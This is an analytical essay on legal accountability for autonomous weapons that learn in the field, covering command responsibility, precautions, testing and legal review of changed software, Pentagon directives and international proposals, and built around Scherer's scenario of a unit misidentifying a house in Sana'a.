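Scherer imagines a model of autonomous weapon that several armies have used without breaking the laws of war. An American lieutenant general orders fifty units of this model into urban combat during a conflict in the Persian Gulf. One of the fifty has already fought in cities in the Caucasus and, during the current war, in the desert. A major sends that unit to help a platoon fighting block by block in Sana'a. The platoon's lieutenant, who has lost several men to snipers, orders it to accompany a squad and strike any sniper nest it detects. All three officers have given similar orders to this model before, without incident.

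The unit fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house with no snipers in it and kills ten civilians. It misidentified the house because snipers in the Caucasus had often used houses with similar features. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that snipers were unlikely to use this house, because glare from a nearby glass building reduces visibility there when American patrols usually pass.

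Two faults combine here. The weapon's designers had not programmed it to consider glare, which would affect all fifty units. But this unit had learned to associate certain houses with snipers during its service in the Caucasus, so the major, who is the local commander in this story, might have avoided the second fault by sending a different unit.

A soldier who has trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other. Scherer thinks soldiers need two kinds of knowledge for a learning weapon. "Type training" covers how the model works and how it learns. "Unit familiarity" means knowing what a particular unit has learned in earlier operations. The three officers had experience with the model, but nothing in the story suggests they had unit familiarity.

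### Scherer's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, officers answer for a violation only if they knew or should have known that it would occur.
2. For a learning weapon, that knowledge requires unit familiarity as well as type training.
3. Officers will seldom have unit familiarity, because a unit collects a huge amount of data in combat and it is hard to tell which parts will matter in the next battle.
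4. Courts will therefore seldom be able to hold an officer responsible for what the unit does.

Scherer is more cautious than this outline suggests. He says a finding of command responsibility would be difficult but not impossible, and he wants new or heavily amended rules. But he thinks it's unclear whether existing law could hold anyone responsible if command responsibility fails. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) supports the third premise, noting that commanders often lack technical expertise.

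### What the law expects an officer to know

Scherer states the legal test in two ways that are not equivalent. He first says the officer must have had reason to expect the specific violation. He then says the officer must have had actual information that the subordinate was likely to commit that type of violation, or at significant risk of doing so. The second test is easier to meet, because an officer might have known that a unit tended to fire at harmless houses without being able to predict an attack on a particular one.

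Customary law is closer to the second version. According to *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, a 2021 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they "knew, or had reason to know" of the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or punish those responsible. Additional Protocol I refers instead to information that should have enabled the superior to draw the right conclusion at the time. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the test for a military commander is "should have known". The ICRC regards all of these as versions of constructive knowledge, meaning that a court can treat commanders as if they knew what they had good reason to know.

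The guide also says that a superior who fails to keep informed can be held responsible. This weakens Scherer's argument, because ignorance of a unit's history does not automatically excuse an officer. Experts disagree about how far the duty to stay informed goes. *"Reason to know" in the international law of command responsibility* (2022) describes a reading of the precedents that would clear commanders who had evidence within easy reach and never looked at it. The article rejects that reading and argues that commanders have reason to know of a crime when ordinary supervision produces information that would alert a reasonable person. It adds that American military courts have often required actual knowledge. Scherer's demand for actual information therefore fits American practice better than it fits the ICC Statute. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, describe the doctrine as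 covering "foreseeable" violations, although Scherer considers foreseeability a side issue at most.

If ordinary supervision of a weapon includes reading its service record, the major would have learned that the unit had fought in the Caucasus, and type training would have taught him that this model carries what it learns in one place to another. That knowledge is probably still too little to make him liable. If general awareness that a weapon sometimes errs were enough, officers would be liable for every error by every unit they sent, and the ICRC is clear that command responsibility is not strict liability (liability without fault).

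If the unit had already fired at two empty houses that week, the major would have had reason to expect another such attack, even without knowing what the unit had learned or why. The second premise is therefore too strong. Familiarity with the unit is one way to get a warning, but a record of incidents or a test result can also provide one.

### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Command responsibility may not apply to weapons at all. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that the doctrine concerns a relationship between people. Judges assessing effective control consider, for example, whether the superior could promote or discipline members of a force. Officers can withdraw an autonomous weapon or confine it to an area, but they can do the same with any other weapon. The doctrine also requires a subordinate who has committed a crime and whom a court could punish, and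 a machine cannot have the mental state that a crime requires. Spadaro finds similar difficulties in treating the weapon's human operator as that subordinate. The lieutenant in Scherer's story, for example, wanted to hit snipers, not civilians.

If Spadaro is right, command responsibility for the deaths in Sana'a fails no matter how much the major knew about the unit.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the doctrine by recognising AI systems as "digital subordinates". They write mainly about software that recommends targets to people, such as the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel. Under their proposal, developers and procurement officers could also count as commanders, which would give prosecutors more people to charge. It would not supply the missing knowledge, because a developer cannot know what a unit will learn after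 delivery. Spadaro's account seems closer to current law, while Scharf and Bazzy describe how courts might develop it.

Officers can also be directly responsible for their own orders, which the ICRC treats separately from failing to control subordinates. Direct responsibility seems a more natural way to judge a major who chooses a weapon and gives it a task. But the law article *War Torts* points out that nobody is directly liable for a violation that no one intended or recklessly caused, whether one compares the weapon to an ordinary weapon or to a soldier who has gone rogue. Whether an officer was reckless depends largely on what they knew about the risk. Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal also depends on knowledge, because it would make people liable as accessories if they knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely. Information about the unit therefore still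 matters even if Spadaro is right about subordinates.

### Soldiers and ammunition

One reply to Scherer is that soldiers differ from one another too, and commanders can't see inside their heads. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) discusses a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Nobody can say exactly what it will do because nobody knows what it will find, but the same is true of soldiers on that mission. Wood compares complex military AI to combat dogs. A dog's handler can usually predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog that would look the same to a stranger. He recommends a dedicated handler for each AI-enabled combat system, or for a small group of linked systems. The major could then ask the handler about the unit, which would greatly weaken the third premise.

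But Wood assumes that the systems do not learn during operations, and Scherer's unit does. A handler who knew the unit before the Caucasus might have been wrong about it afterwards. Even an approved update can leave a user's expectations out of date, as it did for the players in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

Soldiers differ from weapons in other ways. Spadaro notes that military training relies on soldiers' common sense and basic morality, and that the threat of punishment can deter them. A soldier transferred from the Caucasus would also know that Sana'a is a different city with different houses. If a soldier deliberately kills civilians, the soldier can be punished even if the commander knew nothing.

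The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons do not create a special accountability gap, because there may also be nobody to punish after a soldier's honest mistake. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, attributes the gap to people's lack of control over how the weapon chooses its targets. Heller is right that mistaken killings with nobody to punish are not new, but his comparison is less reassuring about learning weapons, because an officer may be unable to find out what led to the mistake or which other units would repeat it.

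Another reply is that commanders already rely on the certification of ammunition they cannot inspect. A gun crew trusts its shells because a sample from the same production lot was tested. Wood similarly argues that soldiers using simple autonomous weapons need to know when the weapons will and won't work, but don't need to be able to design or repair them.

When a drone's weights are frozen, test results for one copy of its build apply to every drone with the same files and equivalent hardware. But a drone that has learned in the field has changed since it was tested, and there may be no other like it now.

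Scherer's contrast with the howitzer therefore depends on whether a weapon changes after certification. A locally retrained drone can still be like the howitzer in this respect, provided that its new model is tested and approved separately before anyone installs it.

### Sending a unit of unknown configuration

Sending a unit without knowing what it is running may itself be a breach of an officer's duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. This duty covers the officer's own decision, so it applies whether or not a weapon can be a subordinate. On this view, the third premise does not excuse an officer for sending the unit, because it was a reason to keep the unit back.

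States generally understand "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The commander with twelve drones could attest the eight drones in contact within seconds. Skipping that check before an attack near a village would be hard to justify. So would sending drone 8, whose weights are unknown, to choose targets there if a verified drone with the same equipment was ready to launch.

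The alternatives affect the answer. Suppose a verified drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target in 1 per cent of encounters. An unverified one has a 90 per cent chance of being equally good and a 10 per cent chance of running a version that makes this mistake in 8 per cent of encounters. Its overall risk is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 1.7\% .$$

The risk from the unverified drone is 70 per cent higher than the risk from the verified one. But if the only alternative is artillery fire on a busy crossroads, the unverified drone may be the more careful choice. A rule against ever using an unverified unit could endanger civilians and would give the enemy another reason to jam the checks.

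Relying on precaution has two further difficulties. First, a check of the unit's files might not have saved anyone in Sana'a. The unit could have had an intact log and exactly the weights it had learned, so the major would also have had to ask whether that learning suited the city. Second, the ICC Statute does not list a failure to take precautions as a separate crime. A breach might lead to military discipline or make the state responsible, but a prosecutor could not charge it as a war crime on its own.

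The precaution argument is still useful because it concerns what officers should do before an attack. In Scherer's story, the people who used the unit in the Caucasus were best placed to know what it had encountered there. The major knew where it was going next, and soldiers in Sana'a knew about the glare. Nobody had all three pieces of information when the unit went out.

### What to show the commander

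A commander may have only a minute or two to use such information. Wood describes a similar problem with software that explains its own decisions. A short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, while a full one may overload a soldier in combat. As an example of a failure between people and machines, he cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter, killing 290 civilians. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and poor cooperation between units, and doubts that the system's inner workings were at fault.

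Some kinds of information available to a commander would have helped the major in Sana'a more than others. The entries below are illustrations.

| Information | What the major might have seen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | 64 letters and digits | meaningless to a person; a computer has to compare it |
| Version number | the same build number on all fifty units | may not change when a unit learns |
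| List of behavioural differences | "marks more houses as sniper positions than the approved model does" | someone must have run the right test |
| Training history | "cities, Caucasus; desert, Gulf; no incidents" | records experience, not what the unit learned from it |
| Permitted-task label | "not cleared to choose targets in Sana'a" | gives no reason, and may be wrong |

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed a training history in 2016. In Scherer's story, such a history could have prompted the major to ask whether houses in the Caucasus resemble those in Sana'a. But the unit's clean record might equally have reassured him. Scherer's third premise is also a problem for this proposal, because even a complete history may not reveal which experience will matter next.

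The commander also has limited time to read. If each of eight drones has a history of 40 missions and each entry takes ten seconds to read, the commander needs 53 minutes. Reading five behavioural differences per drone, at four seconds each, takes under three minutes, and reading one label per drone, at two seconds each, takes 16 seconds.

The label therefore seems the best thing to show first, along with its reason, such as "not cleared to choose targets in towns because it learned elsewhere and has not been tested here". The commander could open the list of differences when choosing between two cleared drones. Staff could read the training history while planning, and investigators could use it after an incident. The ground station can use the hash in the background to check that the label belongs to the files in the drone. If the weights change, the label should lapse automatically.

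Wood warns that explainability could become an "ethical check box", with people deploying a system because it has the feature, even if nobody can predict its behaviour. A permitted-task label could be misused in the same way. The label should distinguish "not cleared" from "not tested" and list the test conditions, so that a commander does not assume a drone cleared for open roads at noon is also cleared for a village in fog.

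Labels would also make it clearer who was at fault. A major who ignored a "not cleared" label could hardly claim to have had no warning. If the label wrongly cleared the unit, the major would be like an artillery officer with a faulty but certified shell, and investigators would turn to the people who had tested and approved the unit.

### Marines who trained their own vehicle

Users may want their unit to differ from others, although such differences have so far mostly been a problem for the commander to manage. Users may also know their unit better if they have trained it themselves. *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a thesis by a US Marine Corps officer, starts from the complaint that troops often leave autonomous systems unused because they doubt the systems' performance and reasoning. *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that followed.

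The participants were 40 infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, who all played a video game in which they drove a small tracked vehicle. One group believed their play was training the vehicle's behaviour, while the control group used the game to learn what an off-the-shelf vehicle could do. Each Marine then used a real vehicle to inspect a courtyard and clear a building, and chose whether to operate it by remote control or let it work autonomously. During the mission, the Marine also had to count blocks on a screen, which stood in for a squad leader's other work.

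In fact, a hidden researcher drove the vehicle for everyone. It was never autonomous and had learned nothing. The researchers told anyone who chose remote control that it was not working. The driver imitated each Marine's habits in the game for the first group and followed a fixed script for the control group.

| Result | Marines who "trained" the vehicle | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 | 9 of 21 |
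| Average score in trust survey (highest 7) | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Average glances at the robot's screen | 37.2 | 36.6 |

More of the Marines who thought they had trained the vehicle chose autonomy, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.167). Bad weather had ended the experiment early, and the researchers would have needed roughly 70 Marines in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. They also found no significant difference in trust. The only clear result was that the Marines who thought they had trained the vehicle spent about 28 per cent longer in the game, although both groups had the same tasks.

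This is weak evidence that Marines want vehicles that behave in their own way. The study does not show that personal training makes a vehicle safer or easier to predict, because no vehicle learned anything and the researchers did not test the Marines' predictions. The extra time might have made the first group more familiar with the unit. But Yurkovich and colleagues also mention the "IKEA effect", in which people value something more because they helped make it. A Marine might therefore prefer a personally trained vehicle even if it performed worse than the standard one.

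In their plan for real vehicles, a vehicle would demonstrate a new behaviour in a simulation, and its human teammate would have to authorise the change during a pause in operations. The decisions they mention leaving to the vehicle are non-lethal, such as its speed, its place in a formation and whether to go around an obstacle. A force could allow personal differences in these while keeping the same targeting model in every unit. It would still have to test the combinations, since a vehicle that approaches faster or by another route gives its targeting model different views.

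Under the plan, vehicles would stay in a shared "RoboPool", and each Marine would carry the trained behaviour on a separate device and load it into a vehicle before a mission. The same vehicle could then behave differently on Monday and Tuesday if a different Marine had used it each day, so a maintenance record for the vehicle would no longer be enough. A commander who borrowed it on Wednesday would need to know whose behaviour was still loaded, and might have to find that Marine to learn what to expect.

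## Who tests and approves a change after fielding

When a ground station marks a drone as cleared for a task, the commander relies on the people who tested and approved the drone's software. A new weapon goes through trials before anyone uses it. Such trials are harder to arrange for build 9 of a weapon already at the front, and harder still for weights that a drone changed by itself last night.

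### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2012 edition required a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. The January 2023 edition does not use the term or mention machine learning. The table compares the wording of the two editions. "T&E" stands for test and evaluation.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
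|---|---|---|
| Changed software | "A regression test of the software shall be applied" | "System software will be tested using best-available DoD means and methods" |
| New or revised operating state | "shall undergo integrated T&E" | "appropriate and tailored additional T&E", as the test director decides |
| Substantially different algorithms | no separate rule | new approval by senior officials |

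In both editions, the purpose is to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". A regression test is still the obvious way to check this, but the 2023 text leaves more to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees trials under realistic conditions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes the rule more strictly, saying that a change to a system's operating state, "for example, due to machine learning", would send the system back for testing. The machine learning example comes from the research service, not the rule. New weights change a drone's configuration but may not change its operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking. A retrained drone would then need the general check of its safety features but might not trigger the additional tests for new states, even though it now attacks different objects.

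Unless an exemption applies, three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive ones are exempt. Since 2023, a modified weapon has needed both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Retraining a model to recognise the same truck under a new net would probably not require new approval, but adding boats to its target list might. The directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference, and ten small updates could together amount to one even if none does alone.

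A workshop that loads a target-picking program into a semi-autonomous drone makes it autonomous, so the drone may then need senior approval. The directive makes the top American regional and functional commanders responsible for preventing such changes without approval. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive did not let the waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of any "intended" modification. That word fits local retraining, but it is a poor fit for learning in the field because nobody intends the particular change that a drone makes to itself.

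The services must also monitor fielded weapons for changes that call for more testing. Some evidence suggests that project teams do not always plan for this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But the office that teaches project teams the department's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

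### The update ordered in June 2026

A new edition of the directive has been due since 3 September 2026. President Trump signed the memorandum ordering it on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and the department had 90 days to issue it. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the department must also review the directive every year.

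No public report of a new edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though the department may still have met the deadline. The secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but the notice need not be public. Until the text is public, outsiders cannot tell whether it restores a regression test or mentions learning.

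The memorandum allows for either a looser or a stricter directive, since it calls for both faster adoption of AI and reliable, controllable systems. Outside the department, much of the debate has been about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them. Two U.S. Senate bills deal more directly with testing. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require the test director to publish standards for testing the AI components of autonomous weapons, including their reliability and robustness. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would set requirements for how the department reviews and verifies such weapons.

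The yearly review could prove the most useful part of the order. The 2023 edition replaced one that was more than ten years old, and Scharre (2023) points out that the deep learning revolution began the year the older edition came out.

### Who would own the baseline

Someone also has to maintain each weapon's configuration baseline. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring scattered drone programmes together. The project to create it is called Agincourt. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and that its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces with industry.

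The published plans do not name an owner for software baselines. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes how the department would divide the work in the meantime. A small Pentagon office for unmanned systems would handle development testing. A joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment, and the services' purchasing organisations would spend most of the money. A baseline combines test results, an approval and a record, so each of these bodies could hold part of it. The purchasing organisations seem the most likely owners, because their contracts determine whether the force receives a model's weights and is allowed to change them. A rival plan from the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing.

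The project's approach to buying weapons makes ownership more important. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter from the project's leaders, who want each theatre to "build its own mix" of systems. They also want competitions, exercises and combat performance to determine which products the force buys in quantity. If a drone did well in Europe with weights that a workshop there had retrained, and commanders in the Pacific then ordered the same product with the factory's weights, they would be buying a configuration that nobody had seen succeed. Because a combat result is evidence about the configuration that produced it, commanders need a record of that configuration along with the result.

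### The testing dilemma

Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the American armed forces can now field software faster than they can assess it. The Navy updated its Aegis combat system on a ship at sea in 2024. The Replicator drone programme awarded some contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes. Testing has not sped up to match, and a Defense Science Board study they cite found that the gap was widening. Testers have to show that each change works and that it did not break something else.

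The difficulty is that a useful update loses value while it waits for its tests. A simple model shows how the two pressures balance. Suppose an update against a new decoy is worth $v$ per day of use and the enemy will abandon the decoy after $L$ days. Without testing, there is a chance $q$ that the update contains a serious flaw, which would cost $H$. Testing for $T$ days shrinks that chance by the factor $e^{-T/\tau}$, so a small $\tau$ means fast testing. The expected value is

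$$V(T) = v\,(L-T) - q\,H\,e^{-T/\tau},$$

and it is highest at

$$T^{*} = \tau \ln\frac{qH}{v\tau} .$$

Take $v = 1$, $q = 10\%$ and $H = 200$. These numbers are invented.

| | Slow testing ($\tau$ = 3 days) | Fast testing ($\tau$ = 1 day) |
|---|---|---|
| Best testing time | 5.7 days | 3.0 days |
| Chance of a flaw at release | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Value if the decoy lasts 30 days | 21.3 | 26.0 |
| Value if the decoy lasts 7 days | −1.7 | 3.0 |

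Releasing the 30-day update without tests would be worth only 10, so even slow testing is worth the delay. But if testing is slow, the force should keep its old model when a decoy lasts only a week. Fast testing makes an update for that decoy worthwhile and also leaves fewer flaws.

The model weighs military advantage against the risk of a serious flaw. If the flaw could cause attacks on civilians, a force might reasonably reject that trade-off and instead set a maximum acceptable chance of a flaw. If that limit were 0.1 per cent, slow testing would take 13.8 days to reach it and fast testing 4.6, so slow testing would always finish too late for a one-week decoy.

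### What software can test and what a small change can skip

Much of the testing is repetitive work that software can do, such as comparing two builds on stored pictures or checking that the compiled file matches the approved one. Schmidt and colleagues describe AI tools that generate test cases from written requirements and trace which parts of a system depend on one another.

Simulation can cover situations too dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a large swarm under jamming, but testers first have to show that the simulation matches reality. Schmidt and colleagues cite the F-35 fighter's simulator. It eventually provided the tests the programme needed, but its development showed how hard it is to build a simulation that decision-makers can trust.

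People still have to label new footage, fly the drone past real vehicles, check what automated tools produce and decide how much risk is acceptable. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules in force since 8 September 2026, under which a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Development teams must also record the models, versions and main datasets they used to write or test software. This record covers only the programmers' tools, so a weapon programme would need a similar one for the model inside the weapon.

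Testers can also save time by reusing test results that still apply. Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that limits repeat reviews, but only for weapons that shoot down drones. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's release, reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials must reuse test results from other services and can give interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected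 copy of the memorandum in November.

The word "configuration" is useful in such a rule because it means that an earlier review does not cover a unit whose software has changed. The rule also needs a way to tell whether a change is material before anyone has reviewed it. The size of the change is a poor guide, since changing a single number, such as the attack threshold, can change when a unit attacks.

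Sometimes testers can work out a change's effect exactly. If they raise the threshold for attacking from 0.70 to 0.80, the model's scores stay the same, so they can look up which test objects scored between the two values. The drone's decision changes only on those objects, and it now holds back on all of them. The testers don't need to recheck them for wrongful attacks, but they do need to count the enemy vehicles the drone now passes by and consider that it will meet other things as it flies on.

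| Change | Earlier evidence that still applies | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised from 0.70 to 0.80 | the model's stored scores | missed targets; sharing of targets between drones |
| New map in the same format | recognition results | navigation over the new area |
| Retrained weights | autopilot and radio tests | all recognition tests, including cases the old model got right |
| New rule for which drone attacks | recognition results | trials with every build the drone may meet |

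The middle column is safe only if the parts are independent. CrowdStrike's faulty update was only a data file, but it crashed the program that read it.

A deadline for each review does not prevent a backlog. If a force approved twelve new models a day and each needed a legal review that took the full ten days allowed, 120 models would be under review at any moment.

### Reviews that look ahead

The legal review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states that joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Each state chooses its own procedure, and only a few are known to carry out reviews. The United States is one of them, although it never joined the protocol. States that review weapons generally treat a modified weapon as new if the modification could affect its legality.

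A reviewer of ordinary ammunition checks whether the ammunition itself is lawful and leaves the choice of targets to the soldiers who use it. When a weapon chooses its own targets, the reviewer must also check that it can comply with the law on attacks, which means judging how accurately it tells soldiers from civilians. There is no settled standard for how accurate it must be. If the weapon keeps learning after fielding, a single review beforehand would have to foresee everything it might encounter and what it might learn as a result, which is probably impossible for all but the simplest systems.

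Many legal scholars therefore favour repeated reviews after fielding. The obvious objection is that a weapons review is meant to prevent unlawful use. If reviewers look at learned behaviour only once a month, a weapon may have been using that behaviour for weeks. The best answer in the legal literature is that each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and also everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. In symbols,

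$$R(c, n) \subseteq A ,$$

where $c$ is the configuration at the time of the review, $R(c,n)$ is the set of configurations the unit could reach in the next $n$ encounters, and $A$ is the set that the reviewers have found lawful. If a unit could leave $A$ sooner than the next review, the state must either review earlier or restrict the learning.

For example, the drone that adjusts its own threshold starts at 0.70 and can move it by at most 0.01 per encounter. If reviewers find every value from 0.65 to 0.80 acceptable, the next review must take place within five encounters. If the threshold has fallen to 0.66 by then, the following review is due after just one more. A schedule in days would not work, because a drone may have five encounters in an hour or none in a week. The crew could reset the threshold to 0.70 to allow another five encounters, but the drone would lose what it had learned.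 A run-time monitor that blocks values outside the range would make repeated reviews of the threshold unnecessary.

This account of what the law should require is convincing because it keeps every review preventive, but it is much less practical for a recognition model. Nobody can list the weights a network might reach after fifty encounters, and a lawyer could not tell from such a list what the drone would attack.

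### Optimising and modifying

The same argument includes a distinction between two kinds of learning, meant to limit the number of reviews. A weapon optimises if it gets better at a fixed goal without increasing the risk of unlawful behaviour, and this needs no new review. It modifies its behaviour if the learning goes further, for example by adding a new type of risk to civilians or increasing an existing one. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target is optimising, while one that learns to fire closer to civilians than the first review assumed has modified its behaviour, even if it hits more targets.

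Scherer's story about the house in Sana'a is a hard case for this distinction. The unit's goal was always to find snipers. Suppose that what it learned in the Caucasus helped it find more of them there and fire at fewer harmless houses. By this test, that learning was optimisation and needed no review. In Sana'a, the same learning led it to kill ten civilians, though nothing in the unit had changed on the way. Whether its learning counts as optimisation therefore depends on where an officer sends it, so a move to a new city should prompt a review just as new weights do. The American directive partly addresses this by including "intended operational environments" among the differences that can require a new senior review.

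Recognition models cause a second problem. Suppose a drone used to attack 20 of every 1,000 tractors by mistake, and after some learning it attacks only 10 but also attacks one ambulance in 1,000, which it never did before. If it meets far more tractors than ambulances, civilians are safer overall, but the drone needs a new review because the type of risk has changed. Most updates to a recognition model are likely to change the type of risk, because retraining usually introduces some new errors. Someone would also have to test the drone to discover that it attacks ambulances, and the distinction was meant to avoid that testing.

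The line between ordinary learning and modification works well where learning changes a few numbers with known effects, as in aiming. For target recognition, it seems safer to treat any change to the weights as a modification until tests show otherwise. Some lawyers suggest a one-way rule under which a weapon may learn to recognise civilians more reliably but may never loosen the limits that people set. This rule suits a threshold that can only go up, but it is harder to apply to a neural network, because the same weights are used to recognise both tanks and ambulances.

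### Units that learn separately

If each unit learns from its own experience, reviewing one gives lawyers little information about the next. If a review takes one person two working days and every unit needs one each week, the commander's twelve drones would need about five full-time reviewers, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 400. Getting the reviewers to the front with the right equipment would also be difficult.

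Researchers have looked at weapons that report their own changes, so that only units that have learned something significant need a review. If one unit in twenty reported such a change each week, 20 reviewers could handle all 1,000 units. But the reporting program would have to recognise which changes are legally significant, the same task that makes the reviews slow, and a change involving the ambulances would go unreported if the program missed it.

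A state has three broad ways to avoid reviewing every unit.

| Approach | What reviewers examine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what a unit can learn | the whole permitted range, once | the unit cannot adapt beyond the range |
| Review the learning process | how many test copies of the unit turn out after learning | rare failures need thousands of copies |
| Ban in-field learning | each new model, once for all units that receive it | units out of contact cannot adapt |

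Limits require the least review where they are possible, because one review of the range from 0.65 to 0.80 covers every drone that stays inside it. They suit thresholds, aiming corrections and routes, but are of little use for weights, since no simple range of weights corresponds to lawful behaviour.

Reviewing the learning process means testing whether it reliably produces acceptable weapons. Testers could give many simulated copies different experiences and examine what each becomes. If 59 copies all turn out acceptable, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of real units would go wrong, provided the simulated experiences resemble the real ones. In a fleet of 1,000, that could still mean almost 50 bad units. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would require 2,995 copies, all acceptable. Random simulations also cannot reproduce an enemy's deliberate choice of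 what the real units experience.

A ban on in-field learning would sacrifice little capability at present, because forces appear to have fielded hardly any weapons that learn this way. Forces could still retrain models locally, testing and approving each new model once, however many drones receive it. The ban would become a greater handicap if jamming kept reusable boats or ground vehicles out of contact for weeks while the enemy changed its decoys. For now, the most workable policy is probably to ban in-field learning for target recognition and allow it within fixed limits for other functions.

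### What states and the Red Cross have proposed

Governments have taken different positions on learning weapons. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, accepts systems that learn or update continuously. It is not legally binding, but it asks states to make sure, through processes such as monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. This test is nearly the same as the one in Directive 3000.09, but the declaration expressly applies it to self-learning systems.

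China raised a much narrower concern in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. It listed "evolution" among the basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, meaning that the device learns from its surroundings and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise a definition with this requirement because it excludes most weapons that exist or will soon exist. The requirement is also hard to apply in advance, since designers cannot list the abilities that would surprise them. A drone that slowly becomes worse at telling trucks from ambulances would not meet it, because its capabilities have not expanded.

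The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it has described as weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This description covers gradual deterioration as well as surprising new abilities, so it fits the problem of drift better than China's criterion does. The ban would probably allow a drone that adjusts its threshold within a narrow range but not one that retrains its own recognition model in the field, which the Political Declaration would allow with monitoring. Much would depend on the meaning of "sufficiently", since even a model with frozen weights makes some errors that nobody can explain.

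States returned to the matter in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Anews reports that the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The experts may propose a binding protocol but don't have to. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee vote the month before.

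The mandate does not specify how an instrument would treat a weapon that changes after its approval. The experts would have to define when a changed weapon counts as a new one and who must notice the change. If their rules cover only weapons as the makers deliver them, a drone that a workshop retrains a week later would still be subject only to Article 36 and its own government's requirements.
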